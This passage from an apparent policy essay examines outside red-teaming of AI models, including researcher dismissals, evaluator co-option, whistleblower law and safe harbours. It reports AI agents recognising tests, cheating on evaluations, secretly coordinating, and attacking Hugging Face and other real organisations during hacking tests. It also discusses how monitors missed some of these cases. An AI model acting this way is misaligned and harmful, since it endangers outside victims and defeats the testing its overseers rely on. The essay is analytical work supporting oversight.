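| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked the IT department to remove her access, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

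Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when.

OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), the company's research leaders said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which leaves it unclear what the problem was.

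The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that they worked on safety and had openly challenged the company, or that Korbak was supposed to deal with METR. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them passed on a secret, which rules OpenAI thinks they broke, or whether it would have dismissed an employee who hadn't challenged it for the same thing. The disappearing messages make these questions harder to settle, because the missing text can't be used as evidence for or against the researchers.

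Both explanations could be partly true, because a company may punish a real breach more readily when the person has been a nuisance. OpenAI may also be unable to describe a leaked secret without repeating it. Dzakovic's case is a reason for caution, because he was right about the danger but investigators didn't find the plot he suspected. He did, however, get an investigation by people who could read the files and question his managers. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) took the dismissals as a sign that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

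### What fear does to an outside assessment

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worries employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

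Even a little fear could do damage, though. Suppose five employees know about a problem, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. If they decide independently, the assessor has about an 83% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the assessor's chance falls to about 41%. If only one person knows, it falls from 30% to 10%. Fear therefore reduces the chance of discovery by a larger proportion when few people know about a problem, and an assessor is also least likely to find such problems in the documents.

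After October, the rule that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an unapproved employee may put off even more people.

Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, so the worst version of that fear did not come true. Unclear rules remain a problem, however. According to Korbak and colleagues, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still working out its policies as it went along. If so, even a careful employee could have broken a rule that was still being written.

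They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations. The blogger thezvi thought clear, good rules would be an important early test of the company's intentions. A page listing the permitted channels, the forbidden subjects and whom to ask when in doubt would protect secrets as well as employees.

### How co-option works

Some of the ties that could co-opt AI testers are well documented. Their effect on findings is mostly a matter of inference.

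**Hope of repeat work** is easy to document. METR thanked the four companies that took part in its early-2026 risk report and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late in the year. METR and Redwood Research also admitted that they drafted their Hugging Face report partly with future invitations in mind. This is some direct evidence of pressure on the report's wording, but it doesn't show that the conclusions were under pressure too.

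**Dependence on access** predates the current agreements. METR's first tests for Anthropic and OpenAI were informal pilots, with no commitment to future access, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Access now requires METR's staff to follow confidentiality rules, and *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies.

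Those rules are sensible, since no developer would give access to an evaluator that leaks confidential information. But they mean that the people who know most about a developer are the least free to criticise it outside an agreed report. It is not publicly known whether anyone at METR has softened a judgment to keep access.

Staff often move between evaluators and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Both then pressed OpenAI to accept more outside scrutiny, so they don't fit the usual worry that evaluators will go easy on a company that might hire them. If their dismissal puts similar people off working at OpenAI, the evaluators who still want jobs there may be less inclined to argue.

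**Shared social circles** overlap with these moves. In 2025 Korbak, Balesni and Wang joined leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in writing a paper about monitoring models' reasoning. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to stop models from secretly subverting the company's control, and will now judge whether OpenAI's models could do so. Korbak and colleagues argue that close contact was essential for building trust during the Hugging Face investigation, and they are probably right. But the risk that friends will share the same assumptions seems greater than the risk that they will hide each other's faults. An assessor who helped develop a method may be slow to ask whether the whole approach is wrong.

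**Guessing what the sponsor wants** was one of the failures the Defense Science Board saw in Pentagon red teams. The idea that AI testers do the same is almost entirely an inference. It would be hard to document, because a tester can do it without noticing. For example, a biologist who knows that a model is due to launch on Thursday may honestly rate a borderline answer as harmless.

### Fixed terms, overlapping testers and written reasons

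A fixed term has to guarantee more than employment or pay, since Dzakovic lost his work even though he kept his salary. It should also guarantee what testers need to test, such as access to models, records and staff, and let the developer withdraw these only for causes both sides listed beforehand.

Rotation removes people who have learned where to look for weaknesses. The TSA's exclusion of the old red team was the worst form of rotation because it removed everyone with that experience at once. Replacing a third of a team each year would keep most of the knowledge.

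Using several testers can reveal that one is too lenient, but only if they all test the same thing. The FAA tried this in 1998, when its operations staff asked the red team to help check whether the local offices' results were valid. According to Dzakovic, the red team found that screeners caught about 10% of test objects at airports where a local office had reported about 90%. Much of the gap must have arisen because the red team's tests were harder, and the agency needed to know that.

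OpenAI's four assessors have separate assignments, so none of them can show that another was too generous. The company could assign one question to two of them. But if it also chose the next year's assessors alone, the assessors might compete to be the most agreeable.

Written reasons would help most in cases like the October dismissals. A useful statement would identify the rule allegedly broken, the act and the date, and the board's safety committee would receive a fuller confidential version. The accused person could respond to the statement and someone else could check it, though it wouldn't prove the managers' motives.

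Companies have an incentive to stay vague about why they dismiss people. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the company gave him a specific reason, which was that he had shared a brainstorming document with three outsiders. He considered the document harmless, and thezvi thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse.

The same rule should apply when a developer ends an outside organisation's access or rejects a member of its team. OpenAI's power to approve individual assessors, which Mother Jones criticised, would let it quietly exclude a known critic. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and extending that right to cover the developer's reason for a refusal would be a small change.

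### California's whistleblower law

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that people who wanted to speak up had no whistleblower protections, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. That summer, OpenAI was revising employment contracts that had restricted former staff from whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024).

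California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and filled part of this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

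If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard addresses mixed motives, which are hard for outsiders to separate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. The FAA's testers would have benefited from a similar system.

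However, the law fits the OpenAI dispute badly. METR is not among the listed recipients of protected disclosures, so employees can't rely on SB 53 to protect what they tell an embedded assessor. Balesni's discussions with senior people inside the company are closer to what the law covers, but a court would have to decide whether a warning that future models might be harder to monitor described a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 also doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluators, because they are not the developer's employees. A short amendment could protect assessors and add them to the list of recipients.

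Legal protection is also slow. Dzakovic filed his disclosure in the autumn of 2001, and his retaliation complaint was still unresolved when Kaplan reported in March 2003. AI developers release several models in that time. Whistleblower laws also do nothing about co-option, because a tester who has been won over sees nothing to report.

### Safe harbour for uninvited researchers

People who test a model without an invitation have no sponsor to please, but the developer can close their accounts, and its terms of service may forbid the testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of suspension or a lawsuit was discouraging useful research. They proposed that companies make two commitments to people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these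 testers, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts for the testing.

Good faith is hard to judge, because a careful researcher and a criminal may type the same request. By 2024, some developers protected security researchers but kept the right to judge good faith themselves. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, and giving anyone suspended a fair way to appeal. This would take the decision away from the company whose product is being tested, much as the Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the factory.

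Companies have since extended protection mostly through bounty programmes. A bounty such as Anthropic's protects testers only if they follow the company's rules about what to test. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It goes further than a bounty because it covers good-faith research on AI systems in general, but it binds only the clients that choose to adopt it.

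## What is new about testing AI systems

Safe harbours and whistleblower laws would help almost any kind of red team. Testing AI models also raises problems that people in the field often call new. Some of these problems are new, but an airport inspector in the 1990s would have recognised others.

### Models that recognise a test or cheat on it

Unlike a submarine, an AI model can sometimes tell when someone is testing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's reasoning showed more awareness of being tested over the course of an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that models misbehaved less when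 they recognised an evaluation, so a good score may partly reflect the model's ability to spot the test.

People behave in much the same way, as the FAA's airport tests and the break-in tests that Zenko described showed. AI testers can try to make a test look ordinary, as the airport red team did with its bags, but it is harder to know which details a model will notice.

In 2026 some of Anthropic's models mistook real organisations for part of a test, or at least said they had. Irregular, a security company, had built tests in which the models had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic's instructions said that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access, and some of them attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) mostly attributes the attacks to the models'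 false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about what a model believed when the only evidence was the model's own statements. One model, Mythos 5, had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

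Investigators have always had trouble with witnesses' explanations of their own conduct. Unlike earlier investigators, people testing an AI system can put it back in the same situation, change one fact and see what it does. This method corrected a public statement that Anthropic had made only weeks earlier.

Cheating makes test results hard to interpret even when it harms nobody. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before release, it got three incompatible estimates, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. If testers count a cheated run as a failure, a model that could have done the task without cheating looks weaker than it is. If they count it as a success, they credit the model with work it didn't do. If they leave those runs out, they may remove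 mostly the hardest tasks, which also makes the model look more capable than it is.

A model may cheat a few minutes into a test run that lasts a day, and someone has to search the run to find where it happened. Officers cheated in war games too, but when Rear Admiral Ugaki did so before Midway, everyone in the room could see it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally, with fewer safeguards than its products have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing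 who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of the same behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not recognise its significance. Staff made repairs and the tests resumed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, adds that on 27 June responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. This failure was not specific to AI. Somebody saw the problem, but the information did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the work.

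OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour.

The quality of the test also mattered. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. A bad test question normally just wastes a human candidate's time, but it can lead a persistent hacking agent to put other people at risk.

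OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents did and how they reasoned. Its own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. This excluded some of the most important questions, and meant the researchers could not give a good account of the managers who kept the tests running, though they could give one of the agents. The researchers used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact any information that was not public.

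The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in September whether it had restricted the researchers' access to information. Two critics, Arnold and Llerena, argued that outsiders could examine the incident only with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams reports that they proposed a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel people to testify. Such a body would suit this kind of incident well, because the incident was caused partly by decisions that OpenAI had no obligation to explain to the researchers.

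### One contractor and four developers

Irregular also tested models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and these broke into outside systems as well. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the access was there to make the tests realistic, but that the developers and the contractor had not fully agreed on procedures. These accounts differ on whether the open connection was simply a mistake, which would matter a great deal if a victim sued.

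Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. The company later found a fourth, which happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. The two victims the company had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

Irregular said all the affected developers knew by late July, yet they told the public one at a time. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Google did not disclose its own until mid-September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the delay in its title. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular's own account did not give the total number of incidents.

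A contractor normally keeps its clients' secrets, and developers would not hire one that didn't. But when the same fault affects several clients, this confidentiality means that nobody is responsible for telling the public how widespread the problem is. A single government agency receiving confidential reports could have noticed the pattern by early August.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a comparable incident with no contractor involved. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was common practice. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because some agents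 reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity, but by then it had been going on for up to three days.

### Scope, containment and liability

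The FAA's agents carried fake bombs, so nobody could get hurt if a bag reached an aircraft. A hacking test of an AI model uses real hacking skills, and its safety depends on the model attacking only systems that are part of the exercise. Zenko's clients often set the scope of tests too narrowly, but in Anthropic's four incidents the instructions set no limits on which systems the model could attack.

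A human tester who came across a computer belonging to someone outside the test would normally stop and call the client. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that, according to Google, Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, but only after gaining access. Anthropic's models were inconsistent. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but when researchers reran parts of that case, the model usually continued.

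Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of trouble. By the end of August it had resumed outside tests of unreleased models under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out these rules, and the table lists the main rules alongside the failures they address.

| Rule for outside testers | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | Models had access that Anthropic thought was closed |
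| Confirm that the task can be solved | Agents strayed when the intended target was out of reach |
| Tell the model what it may and may not attack | The instructions set no limits |
| Monitor each run live and stop it if the model strays | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of runs afterwards |

These are sensible rules, and AISI has announced similar changes to its own tests. The rules also give the developer more say in how outsiders design their work. This is justified for containment, because an outsider's mistake may harm people who aren't involved in the test, but containment would be a poor reason to let the developer choose the questions outsiders study. Similarly, Anthropic had a good reason to stop outside tests for a few weeks, but a developer with a launch approaching might stop them for a weaker reason. Developers should have to say publicly when outside testing stops,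 and whether they release any model before it resumes.

Somebody also has to inspect the contractors. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks of its vendors. If each of Irregular's clients inspects it privately, one may find a fault and fix it without the others finding out. A shared inspection would cost less and protect more people. Irregular has called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests.

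It is less clear who should compensate the victims. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, which is a good attitude but doesn't commit it to paying. The simplest rule would be for the developer to compensate the victim first and recover the money from its contractor later if the contract allows, because a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into can't be expected to work out who configured the test. Contracts should also specify who notifies victims and by when.

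Oversight by OpenAI's board committee has a related gap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays to two models, so it does use its power over releases. But that power could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. A committee that oversees testing needs to approve the riskiest tests in advance, or at least be told quickly when one goes wrong.

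### Findings that go out of date

The submarine programme could spend ten years on a question because the physics of the ocean would be the same at the end. A finding about an AI model may not last until the next release. Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%. Someone who relied on the first figure would misjudge both successors. (The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so even the 30% is hard to interpret.)

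Red teams that attack computer networks have long dealt with software updates, which can remove one weakness and add another. An update usually changes one part of a system, so testers can concentrate on that part, but further training can change any part of an AI model's behaviour.

Reassuring findings about a model tend to go out of date sooner than worrying ones. If testers show that a model can carry out a difficult attack, its successors probably can too, but a finding that it can't may be wrong within months. AISI, for example, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk in tests of earlier models. That decision became an unquestioned part of the test setup, and AISI did not revisit it quickly enough as models improved.

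Investigations can also take so long that they no longer seem worth finishing. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Anthropic had not studied its January incident in as much depth as the others, partly because it involved an early version of an older model. Giving older cases less attention is understandable when time is short, but they can show whether a problem is getting better or worse.

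Testers could write down when each finding stops being valid. A note such as "repeat this if the model gains internet access or completes another round of training" would take a minute to write and might have prompted AISI to look again.

### Training on what testers find

The submarine programme also served the part of the Navy that hunted enemy submarines, which could use the same research into what gives a submarine away. However often the hunters used a finding against Soviet submarines, the same effect would still expose American ones until the Navy changed its boats or tactics.

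AI red teams also serve the people who train the next model. Training on a tester's examples may teach the model to handle those examples without fixing the cause of the failures. The model then does better on the test, but the test can no longer show whether the problem is gone.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to find a cause. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Afterwards it added tests modelled on the incidents, including one with no legitimate solution. It searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single root cause. Newer models did show less of this reasoning on a held-out evaluation. Because Anthropic had not used the evaluation's questions in training, this is much better evidence than a pass on familiar questions.

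The company also tried to create the problem deliberately by training a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack other organisations' systems to complete its task. The same model was less willing before this training, as were several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce much worse behaviour. It doesn't prove that this caused the incidents, and Anthropic presents that explanation as a hypothesis.

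If the hypothesis is right, correcting individual failures is a weak remedy, and developers should repair the training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic had begun to do so in April, when it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. But people had dismissed some accurate warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, which shows that they can ignore an automated critic just as they can a human one.

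Outside testers could give the developer a full description of a fault but only half of their examples, and keep the rest to test the repaired model. Google DeepMind's internal evaluators already do something similar by keeping their questions from the developers. A dangerous fault might justify handing over all the examples at once, but the testers would then need to write new ones to judge the repair.

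### When the tester is also an AI model

In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude agents, working as automated researchers, had done better than human researchers on a narrow alignment problem. A computer could score each attempt, so the agents could learn quickly from their failures. Much of red teaming is less suited to this approach, because nobody can automatically score whether a safety argument is sound or whether the team has asked the right question.

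There may be no alternative to AI for searching large records. After Anthropic found its fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe.

But Anthropic's first search had also used AI agents, and it had missed the fourth incident. The company discovered the missing transcripts before METR had read anything, because it was preparing material for METR's outside review.

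An automated tester is free of the usual pressures towards co-option, but it can be unreliable for other reasons. The Defense Science Board warned about red teams that imagine an enemy just like themselves. A Claude model reviewing another Claude model is an extreme case, because the same developer trained both and may have given them the same blind spots. When Anthropic checked its newer monitors against the incidents, it found that one type would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which had worried the company most.

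In its new rules, Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own containment beforehand, under close supervision. This is practical because the model may be the best hacker available. Any weakness it reports is useful, but if it reports none, the testers still don't know whether the containment is sound, the model searched badly, or it withheld something.

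Independence therefore has to come from the people who use the automated tester. They can choose the questions, have a rival developer's model read the same transcripts, and check a random sample of what both models marked as harmless. Planting known faults would work as well with automated testers as with human ones. The Hugging Face investigators' trouble with their own AI agents showed that outside organisations need these checks as much as developers do.

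### A small pool of testers

The incidents showed how few organisations do this work. Four competing developers used the same contractor for hacking tests. When tests went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, all three asked METR for an outside review. In AISI's case, METR would be reviewing an organisation that helps to fund it. METR may well do this fairly, but an investigator without that tie would be better, and there are few to choose from.

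Secrecy created a similar shortage of specialists for the Pentagon, which may be why the submarine programme's main contractor came from the team that worked on the submarines' missiles. But the Pentagon didn't need specialists for every question, and in missile defence it used young engineers instead.

Large investigations of AI models also depend on computing power that the developer often supplies. A university department could hardly have paid for the credits that Wijk and colleagues used. The researchers also needed unusually high rate limits on OpenAI's models, and they could not have bought access to the research model without OpenAI's agreement.

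Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes the scrutiny that Irregular faced after the breaches. Developers might respond by running more hacking tests themselves. That would remove one source of misunderstandings, but OpenAI's own tests led to the attack on Hugging Face. Fewer outsiders would also learn how to do the work. Governments or a common fund could instead pay for secure computing facilities that several evaluation organisations share. New organisations could then gain experience without first winning a developer's favour, although they would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.
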